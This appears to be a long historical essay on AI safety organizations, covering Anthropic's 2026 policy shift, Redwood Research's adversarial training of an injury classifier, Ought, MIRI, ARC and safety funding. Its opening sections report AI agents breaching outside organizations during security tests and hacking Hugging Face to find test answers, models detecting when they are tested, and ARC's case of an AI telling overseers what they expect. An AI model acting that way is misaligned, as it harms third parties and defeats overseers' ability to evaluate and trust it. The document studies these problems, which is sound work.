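In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change follows from Anthropic's reply to its critics. If a careful company does good only by staying near the front, it can't stop while a rival catches up. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any company in a close race, which is when such a promise matters most.

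### The incidents of 2026 and the call to slow down

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured security tests, some of which had taken place months earlier, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts.

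Both companies then held back some of their work. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training on its latest models in September and shelved a planned release. These pauses are evidence against the worst fears about racing. The episode also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic is the careful alternative to OpenAI at the frontier, because Anthropic's own tests had harmed outsiders and OpenAI's pauses were at least as broad.

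On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Musk echoed Amodei's call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The episode gives some support to the founders' argument about influence, because a smaller or less successful company would have struggled to get such a quick response from its rivals.

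Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* discussed the release alongside Amodei's appeal. The two are consistent if Amodei meant only that everyone should slow down together, and thezvi interprets the public filing of 26 October that way, as saying that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but won't slow down alone. He also thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, since it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement about not wanting to speed up capabilities.

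Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In an earlier draft, it had also conceded that its models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. Companies must by law disclose risks to investors, so the warnings don't prove that Anthropic was unusually candid, but few companies have had to disclose that their product might cause a global disaster.

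The draft included no figure for spending on safety. In September Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety work during a sample week in July, according to the Hindustan Times. That is a small share for a company whose founders wanted large models partly to study safety, though the amount may still be large. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, and even 1% of that would be $73 million, more than half of what it raised at its launch.

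Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic as a researcher in 2026 because of its reputation on safety and resigned that September. According to The State of AI, he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and planned to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips. In 2021 its founders could reasonably say that the race would continue at about the same speed without them, but the company is now too large for that claim to be reasonable.

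## Nonprofits that took up machine learning experiments around 2021

In 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, several nonprofits took up machine learning experiments without planning to build powerful models. Anthropic's founders had started a company because they believed that safety research needs such models, which cost more than donations usually cover.

Machine learning experiments had recently become much easier for nonprofits to run. OpenAI's customers had been able to use GPT-3 over the internet since 2020. In March 2021 EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, released GPT-Neo, a much smaller language model that anyone could download and modify. The labs had published methods that outsiders could build on, and Open Philanthropy was willing to give a new organization millions of dollars in its first year. Christiano's Alignment Research Center was the exception, since it began with theory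 and took up experiments later.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research began in Berkeley in 2021 under Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI. Thomas sat on its board with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. By October it had ten staff and said it wanted to do "lots of alignment work" that would not have happened elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood Research in 2021, totaling $9,420,000. In August 2022 it added a grant of $10.7 million over 18 months. About a third of this money paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several organizations. According to Redwood, people from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy often worked there.

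Redwood Research did not intend to build leading models, so its methods would matter only if the labs used them. Answering questions online in October 2021, it offered a simple model in which a lab uses an alignment technique if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. Redwood planned to reduce the inconvenience by trying techniques at small scale and solving the practical problems, so that a lab could later hire people who had done it before. One staff member guessed that about 30% of the risk from AI accidents came from cases in which somebody had more or less solved the alignment problem but the labs did not use the solution. This approach gave a nonprofit a clear job, but it would not help with a lab that felt little pressure, and Redwood had no plans then to apply any.

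### A filter for violent stories

Christiano suggested the first project, which started in August 2021. Daniel Ziegler led it. He had come from OpenAI's alignment team (Filan 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*) and was first author of the 2019 paper on tuning GPT-2 with human feedback.

The system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. Redwood Research used fictional injuries to stand for catastrophes that a powerful AI system must never cause. It compared the project to OpenAI's research on summaries, except that it aimed to improve worst-case rather than average performance. One failure in 10,000 attempts is an excellent rate for a summarizer, but not for a system whose failures are disasters.

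The stories came from a large archive of fan fiction, and paid labelers decided which continuations described an injury. The rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, so the labelers had to ask whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator counted.

Redwood used a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights to write story continuations, and a smaller model, the classifier, to estimate the chance that each one described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, which the team set at about 0.18%, the system discarded the continuation and tried again. At that level the classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the continuations, so the system needed two to two and a half attempts on average. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as well as unfiltered ones.

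An early version of the classifier made mistakes that any reader would notice. In one story, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the classifier accepted the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect."

Redwood used adversarial training to find and correct such mistakes. People attacked the classifier by writing text describing injuries that it scored as safe, the researchers added these examples to the training data, and the attackers started again on the retrained model. Shlegeris explained that searching for mistakes automatically helps less than one might hope, because any program that can spot text likely to confuse the classifier could become part of the classifier.

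*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported three rounds of attacks on a classifier. Contractors first wrote examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased them, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. For the last round, Redwood built a rewriting tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most.

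The table shows what each round added, and how the resulting classifier did on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 described an injury.

| Training data added | Examples | Share describing an injury | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story snippets | 166,210 | 10% | 2 |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 3 |
| GPT-3's paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2 |
| Attacks written with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 2 |

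About 2.4% of the unfiltered snippets described an injury, compared with roughly 0.003% of those that passed the filter. The classifier had achieved this reduction before any adversarial training because its threshold was strict, which also made it reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. Two or three misses are too few to tell whether the later versions were better or worse. With two misses, the true rate could easily be a tenth of the measured rate or more than three times as high. A precise comparison would have required labels for millions of snippets.

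The evidence that adversarial training helped is how long contractors took to find a new mistake. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

After the training, attackers who used the tool had to do twice as much work, and those without it had to do slightly more than twice as much. The successful attacks also became milder. The worst of ten successful attacks on the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten on the last classifier only hinted that somebody's father had already died.

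### Second thoughts

In September 2022 Redwood's researchers published a much less favorable account of the project. They had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. It still described injuries when given randomly chosen stories, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, which was low enough to pass. The team decided that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive, said it regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a notice to the old post.

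The researchers blamed several of their own choices. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. They retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. They suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognize the style of these attacks. If so, the doubled attack times are weak evidence of how it would handle a different kind of attacker.

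They also thought the task itself was a mistake. The classifier often failed because it wasn't capable enough to understand the story, and a larger model would have understood more. But the catastrophes that worried Redwood require a system skilled enough to break into a data center and feed the operators false information. A system able to do that could also avoid doing it, if its training gave it the right incentives.

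Other safety researchers had welcomed the project. A MIRI newsletter quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely praised experiments on current models, as wanting "more real alignment research of this type". He was curious whether a similar filter, trained to avoid high-impact events in a few areas, would work in new areas on the first try. The project could not test this because the injury filter was unreliable even in the area it was trained on.

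### The criticism of 2023

At the end of March 2023, anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Redwood had produced too little for the roughly $21 million it had received. They wrote that Redwood employed few senior machine learning researchers and left much of its work unpublished. It had two papers at major conferences. The critics also described burnout, sudden dismissals, and conflicts of interest with Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive, Karnofsky, sat on Redwood's board.

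The critics called the failure of Redwood's injury filter unsurprising. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against changes too small to see, and the best defenses still failed on more than half of the pictures in a standard test. Redwood's task was harder because its attackers could write anything they liked.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on later experiments, disagreed with this part. He said that critics could say the same of any ambitious project that fails, and that people had predicted failure for many of his own most successful projects. He thought the team had chosen a good problem but took too long to see that its methods were not working. Some of the delay in the follow-up work came from unfamiliarity with the literature, and the team once spent weeks on a difficulty that specialists already knew about.

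Thomas said that Redwood's most important mistake was growing too fast, and that Karnofsky and another member of Open Philanthropy's staff had warned him about it several times. He felt bad that this had given some employees a worse experience than they expected. But he denied that the team had been ignorant of the field, saying it had read the literature and consulted experts before starting. He also wrote that a comparable classifier from Meta had seemed much easier to fool than Redwood's. One reader noticed that his main reply did not discuss the conflicts of interest.

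The critics estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the Berkeley center's funding but did not produce 3.5 times as much. Their comparison should exclude the money for the shared office, which lowers the ratio to about 2.3. Higher salaries explain part of the remaining gap, since a junior engineer at Redwood earned several times as much as an academic researcher nearby. Even so, the injury filter was a modest result for Redwood's first year. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objected to the critics' anonymity and argued that people accused of bad research or bad character should know who is accusing them. That objection is reasonable for the claims about working conditions, which outsiders could not check, but it matters less for the claims about research and money, most of which outsiders could check.

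Redwood has since changed direction more than once and now works mainly on how people can use AI systems safely even if the systems are misaligned. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5.3 million after the 2022 grant.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had spent its early years running experiments with people to test whether a group could answer a hard question if each member saw only a small part of it. Ought called this idea factored cognition. In one experiment, programmers took turns working on the same puzzle for ten minutes each and passed on only their code and notes.

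The idea came from Christiano's plan to build trustworthy systems out of many small, checkable steps. To find out whether a drug is worth taking, for example, one person might list the relevant trials, another might read a single paragraph to decide whether one trial was double-blind, and a third might compare two results without seeing the rest. If this works for hard questions in general, people could supervise a large piece of reasoning by checking its parts, without anyone having to judge the whole.

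Experiments that need people to answer many small questions are slow. Language models could take over this work once they were good enough to read a paragraph and answer a question. Ought therefore built Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, and started with reviews of scientific literature. Ought's *Elicit* gives three reasons for this choice: scholars already had careful methods for such reviews, new research has to start from what is known, and researchers most wanted help with the literature.

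Ought's *The Plan for Elicit* centers on supervising "reasoning processes, not outcomes". A developer who rewards a system for reports that readers like may get a system that writes persuasive reports. If people instead check how the system finds a paper, reads it and draws a conclusion, they can spot a bad step more easily. Checking these steps matters most for questions whose outcome nobody will know for decades.

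Ought said in its *AMA* that it chose to sell the idea through a product because it wanted its alignment work to be useful immediately. Most alignment research dealt with problems expected from more powerful AI. A product also reveals mistakes quickly. Ought reported that its product, Elicit, still misrepresented its sources about 10% of the time, and called this unacceptable. If a conclusion rests on ten summaries with that error rate and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are accurate is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Breaking a question into steps therefore helps only if the steps are very reliable or somebody checks them.

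Ought openly expected its approach to improve models' reasoning as well as their alignment, so it faces the same objection as human feedback did, that it also makes the product better. Since 2024 the leading labs have made their models much better at reasoning largely by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming, which is closer to supervising outcomes than to Ought's approach. Ought's approach may still be safer, but a developer who adopts it alone could fall behind competitors.

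Elicit, Ought's most lasting product, has since become an independent public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. People use it to find papers, ask questions about them and summarize their findings. It still divides large questions into smaller ones. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved* describes a tool in internal testing that generates many ways a clinical trial could unfold, so that a second model can look for weaknesses in the trial's design.

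### MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI first tried machine learning research in its 2016 agenda. It tried again in November 2021, when it offered to pay writers for a dataset, a project that required hardly any machine learning staff (MIRI, 2021).

The writers would produce "dungeon runs", long stories in the form of a game between a player and a dungeon master, who describes the world and what happens in it. They would also write down the dungeon master's thoughts about what has just changed, what the player is probably paying attention to, and where the tension in the plot lies. MIRI's *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* stresses that these notes had to help produce the next piece of story, so explanations added afterwards would not qualify.

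MIRI hypothesized that a language model trained on such runs would write out its thoughts before continuing the story, which would make the model easier to understand. The operators could read the thoughts, while the player would see only the story. MIRI accepted that the method might also make models more capable, though that was not the goal.

MIRI set aside $200,000 for the first runs, at $20,000 for a full run of about 1,000 steps. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) advertised another $1 million to make the dataset ten times larger, which is half the price per step. By January 2022 one team had submitted a partial run of 266 steps that met MIRI's standard. In March 2023 MIRI ended the $20,000 prizes and cut the rate for new runs from $20 to $10 a step. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. It does not appear to have published a model trained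 on the runs.

The idea worked very well without the dataset. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models solve many problems better if the prompt includes a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Soon, just asking a model to go step by step was often enough. One reader tried this on Redwood's exploding-eyes story, and GPT-3 identified the injury it had missed when asked directly. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because its team had designed the story to fool a different model. The labs' reasoning models now routinely write out such steps.

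MIRI had picked an important question early but chosen an expensive way to study it. It could not have known that large models needed so few examples, but researchers who worked with the newest models every day were better placed to find out. The dataset also would not have shown whether the written thoughts determine the model's output, which remains the main worry about relying on them.

### The Alignment Research Center

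In April 2021, a few months after leaving OpenAI, Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time on a new nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

In *AMA*, a public question session a few days later, Christiano said he had left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and OpenAI was not the best place for it. He said he would probably have left sooner, but Geoffrey Irving's move to DeepMind had put Christiano in charge of the alignment team. The other departures that winter also played a part, because many of the people he liked to talk to were no longer there.

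He is a counterexample to the view that alignment research should be done alongside capabilities research, but he did not reject that view for everyone. He still thought OpenAI was a good place for applied work. He argued that the world might fail simply by doing a poor job at the critical time, and that labs with experienced alignment teams were the best protection against that. Even if alignment needed big new ideas, somebody inside the labs would have to test and adopt them.

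Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to find an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align a powerful AI system. He put his chances at about 50%, and thought most people around him considered success much less likely. ARC's first report, in December 2021, illustrates the work with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might put a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera. The AI's internal predictions may include the theft, so the researchers want to train it to report what it has worked out. But they can check its answers only when they know the truth themselves, and in those cases an honest answer is identical to what a person watching the cameras would believe. Training could therefore teach the AI either to answer honestly or to say what that person would believe. ARC's method was to propose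 a training scheme, look for any imaginable case in which it would fail, and start again.

This work needed no large model and little money. According to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received slightly more than $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, about one thirty-sixth of what Redwood got in 2021 alone. In November 2022, ARC received a grant of $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*.

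ARC then took up a different kind of experiment. A group within it, ARC Evals, tested whether new models had dangerous capabilities, which required access to the labs' best systems. These tests were more limited than TIME suggested when it wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARC when they wanted to know whether to release a model. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, ARC's testers found an early version ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. They could not train it further to see what it might then do, and they did not have the final version. OpenAI decided what they could test and what to do about the results.

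ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit, METR, which still tests leading models. METR's profile of Paul Christiano lists him as a former adviser and board member with no current connection to the organization. He now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MATS still calls him ARC's executive director in its profile of him, but says in another profile that he used to run ARC.

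### Working with other people's models

A downloadable model was more useful to Redwood than a better one available only through an interface. The rewriting tool found influential words by calculating how much a small change in each word's numerical representation would change the classifier's score. Redwood could use GPT-3 to write paraphrases but not for this calculation, which requires the model's weights, because OpenAI did not share them.

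Redwood could download only small models. Its final classifier had 304 million weights, and the team thought this small size caused many of its failures. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character, and the next sentence says they succeeded. Smaller language models continued the story as though nothing bad had happened to her, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood that she had been harmed. A lab team with a larger classifier would have wasted less effort on such misunderstandings. But Ziegler and his coauthors doubted that size would change the basic problem, because even the best models at the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

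Independence from the labs had advantages. Redwood had no product to protect when it announced that its results were weaker than it had claimed, and Christiano could spend years on a problem he thought had an even chance of being solvable. METR can report on a model without having a stake in its sales, but only if a lab gives it access. The nonprofits still depended on their funders. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 94% of the $21 million in funding that Redwood's critics counted, and Karnofsky helped govern Redwood while he ran Open Philanthropy.

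## How many people and how much money moved

Money and researchers mostly did not leave the older institutes between 2016 and 2021, although people often describe this period as a migration of AI safety research into machine learning labs and universities. Funding is easier to check than researchers' moves because Open Philanthropy published the size and date of its grants.

### Open Philanthropy's grants by recipient

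The table below groups Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by recipient. It counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded, even if the grant ran for five years or a partner paid part of it. It uses the latest amount for revised grants and the estimated cost for fellowships.

| Recipients | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs (OpenAI) | $30.0 million | $0 | $30.0 million | 33% |
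| University centers and professors | $12.0 million | $17.8 million | $29.8 million | 32% |
| Independent nonprofits | $4.4 million | $20.5 million | $24.9 million | 27% |
| PhD students (four fellowship classes) | $1.2 million | $5.9 million | $7.2 million | 8% |
| All | $47.7 million | $44.2 million | $91.8 million | 100% |

The table excludes grants for policy and governance, such as those to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. These can be hard to separate from technical grants. For April 2021, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $250,000 to Cambridge for machine learning research, which the table includes, and $291,214 to the Wilson Center for training in AI policy, which it does not. The table also lacks some technical grants, including those to Ought, so the nonprofits' true share is somewhat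 higher than it shows.

Some money is hard to classify. In 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, received $705,000, partly to employ machine learning researchers and partly to support the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. The table counts this money under nonprofits, although much of the work served a university. Universities would rank ahead of AI labs if the table counted it under universities instead, or if it included a further $237,931 that Open Philanthropy lists for a Mila project whose title does not mention safety.

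OpenAI could spend its $30 million grant on anything, so the near tie between labs and universities doesn't show how much each received for safety research. In mid-2017, about three of OpenAI's 55 staff were on its safety team. If the same share of the grant went to safety research, that was about $1.6 million. Counting only that part of the grant, universities received 47% of the money, nonprofits 39% and labs less than 3%. The safety team grew later, so the labs' share was probably higher, but most of what this funder spent on safety research still went elsewhere. The funder gave labs no money after 2018.

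### MIRI kept its funding

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14.6 million in four general grants, not far below the $17.7 million it gave the Berkeley center in three grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* also lists $150,000 for a MIRI program to retrain people for work on AI safety.

Counting grants by award date overstates the Berkeley center's funding for 2016–2021. Its 2021 grant covers five years, so if the center spent it evenly, about $2.4 million fell in 2021, bringing the center's total for the period to roughly $8.1 million. MIRI's last grant ran for two years from 2020, so it could use nearly all of its $14.6 million by the end of 2021 or soon after. By this measure, the funder paid for considerably more work at MIRI than at the center that supposedly replaced it.

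MIRI's share of AI safety spending fell as the field grew. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did almost all AI safety work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Total spending on technical research, strategy and outreach then roughly doubled each year, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI's 2016 budget was $1.75 million, about 27% of the total.

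### Money the grants do not show

Grant totals also leave out what AI labs spent from their own funds, and the labs published no safety budgets. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* includes a guess that each lab researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. A later online estimate put the cost at $400,000 to $600,000. If the three main labs had about 55 safety researchers in 2022, as one count suggests, they were spending $17 million to $33 million a year. Open Philanthropy's technical grants averaged $15 million a year over the whole period. The labs were therefore probably the larger funders of safety research by the end of the period, though both the headcount and the cost per researcher are guesses.

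A rise in lab spending can overstate how much research moved. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warns that a lightly funded nonprofit researcher who joined OpenAI would cost about ten times as much there, while perhaps doing the same amount of work. This is true of researchers on very low pay, but not of MIRI, which had seven research fellows in 2016. Its whole budget that year came to $250,000 per fellow, close to what a lab spends per researcher.

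Investment in the labs was far larger than any of these sums. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, more than all the grants in the table. Much of that money paid for building models, and there is no public figure for how much went to studying their safety.

### Headcounts

The best early estimate of staff comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. It estimates that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. The DeepMind figure is based on anecdotes about hiring, and the estimate excludes academics.

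Later figures come mainly from one person, who listed safety groups online in 2022 and again in September 2025 and estimated how many people worked in each. The table sorts the entries by employer.

| Type of employer | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI labs | 55 | About 90 |
| Universities | 68 | About 135 |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies, independent researchers and others | 154 | About 340 |
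| Government bodies | 0 | About 50 |
| Total | 277 | About 615 |

The 2022 list counts people who work full-time, or the equivalent, on technical research to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. It excludes work on subjects like bias and self-driving cars. Its range for the total is 99 to 558. The estimates for the labs are especially uncertain, and the ranges for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to between 15 and 150. Other estimates from the same year ranged from about 100 to 200.

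Labs and universities together had only 44% of the people on the list in 2022. However, six of the groups listed began that year, and 80 of the people were independent researchers, students and others whom the author found on an alignment forum. Leaving out both gives 157 people, of whom 123 (78%) worked at a lab or university. That share is probably the better guide to where the paid positions were at the end of 2021, provided the older groups did not grow much during 2022.

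The 2025 list has different errors. It counts everyone at organizations that focus on AI safety, which leaves out academics who work on safety without using the name. It gives the Berkeley center ten people, while a reader who worked there put the number at 18. The center's apparent fall from 25 people in 2022 is mostly due to a change in how the author counted. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40, so the table above uses only the larger figure.

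Differences in method also make growth rates unreliable. Rough estimates put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 30 in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021, though the 2017 figure was estimated in 2022. Comparing these with the 2022 list would suggest that the field almost tripled in one year. The list's author calculated steadier growth of 28% a year since 2000 by assuming that every group had added the same number of people every year since its parent organization began. For DeepMind, that implies eight safety researchers in 2016, about twice the estimate made at the time.

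Sources also differ in whom they count. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, lists about ten people on one piece of research by a project called Truthful AI, while the 2025 list counts three full-time staff at an organization of the same name. The problem is larger for academic groups, since a professor may have ten students but only two who work on safety. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, by the compiler of the two lists, suggests that academic safety work has probably grown faster than the new nonprofits, in which case the lists increasingly undercount universities.

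### Why paper counts disagree

Papers have dates and named institutions, but counting safety papers is difficult because it requires deciding which ones are about safety. Riedel and Deibel built a database of research for donors who wanted to compare organizations by their output. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, they include a work only if it was motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI safe and tells readers something substantive about that challenge. A broader count would include any paper on a subject such as robustness or interpretability.

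Of five AI safety papers from 2018, two came from companies and three from universities. The company papers were OpenAI's proposal for debate and DeepMind's plan for reward modeling. The university papers were two from Stanford on certified robustness and one by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on a rival method to Stanford's.

| Definition | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any paper on alignment or robustness | 3 | 2 |
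| Papers directly about much more capable AI | 0 | 2 |

Universities lead under the broad definition but trail companies under the narrow one. A full count would look different, because the Berkeley center published many papers that meet a narrow definition, though some of its work, such as its papers on general methods for reinforcement learning, is borderline.

Judging papers by their researchers' motives adds another problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote both Stanford papers, worried about advanced AI, so a count based on motive might include those papers and exclude the one from Carnegie Mellon, although all three prove much the same kind of guarantee. Only the narrow definition, which measures how many people care about the risks of advanced AI, helps show whether a community moved. The broad one measures how much potentially useful work exists.

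### Moving, entering and relabeling

Safety research at labs and universities can grow when researchers move there from other employers, when new people start their careers there, or when people already doing machine learning begin to call their work safety research. The careers of named people give a rough idea of how common each was.

| Process | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from MIRI or FHI to a lab, a university or a new nonprofit | Jan Leike, Andrew Critch, Buck Shlegeris | 3 |
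| Moved between labs, or from a lab to a new nonprofit | Eleven people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic; Geoffrey Irving, Leike, Paul Christiano, Daniel Ziegler | 15 |
| Started as PhD students | The Berkeley center's 15 listed former students, and 15 Open Philanthropy fellows with substantial safety research, two of whom are in both groups | 28 |

Most of the moves were between labs and came after safety research was already established there, so they did not bring safety research into machine learning. Some of them created a new company, Anthropic. Fewer than half of the eleven people who went there had clearly worked in or near OpenAI's safety team.

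The sample favors new entrants, because universities and fellowships publish lists of their students. But the size of the older institutes also suggests that new entrants outnumbered people who moved from those institutes. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and MIRI and FHI each had ten researchers on the 2022 list, so neither had emptied out. Even if 20 people had left them for labs and universities, far more than the named cases, they would make up 7% of the 277 researchers on that list, or 20% if the true total was only 100.

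Researchers' moves between organizations mattered much more at the beginning. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that several key researchers, whom it doesn't name, had left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI by early 2017. Those companies then had about five safety researchers between them, so even two or three arrivals would have been a large part of the staff. Early arrivals could also set the agenda for the people hired after them, as Leike did at DeepMind.

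Relabeling is the hardest to measure because it doesn't show up in a person's career history. Only three of the 15 Open Philanthropy fellows in the table had described their plans in terms of people's values, preferences or wishes. So at most 12 of them were doing ordinary work on robustness or interpretability that an outsider later counted as safety. Without those 12, the table would still include 16 people who started as students, about five times as many as came from MIRI and FHI.

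The grants to professors also give a rough upper limit on how much was spent on relabeled work. Of the $12.1 million that went to individual professors and their groups, about $2.8 million was for adversarial robustness or machine learning security, which many people already studied for other reasons. Adding Percy Liang's grants raises the figure to $5.7 million, nearly half the total. Some of that money surely paid for research that would not have happened otherwise, so the true amount was probably smaller.

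New entry was therefore very likely the largest of the three among people who worked on the risks of advanced AI. If the definition includes all research on robustness and interpretability, relabeling could easily be larger, since many more people work on those subjects than appear on any of the lists. Researchers can also change how they describe their work quickly. The number who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but that figure doesn't distinguish new researchers from established ones who updated their profiles.
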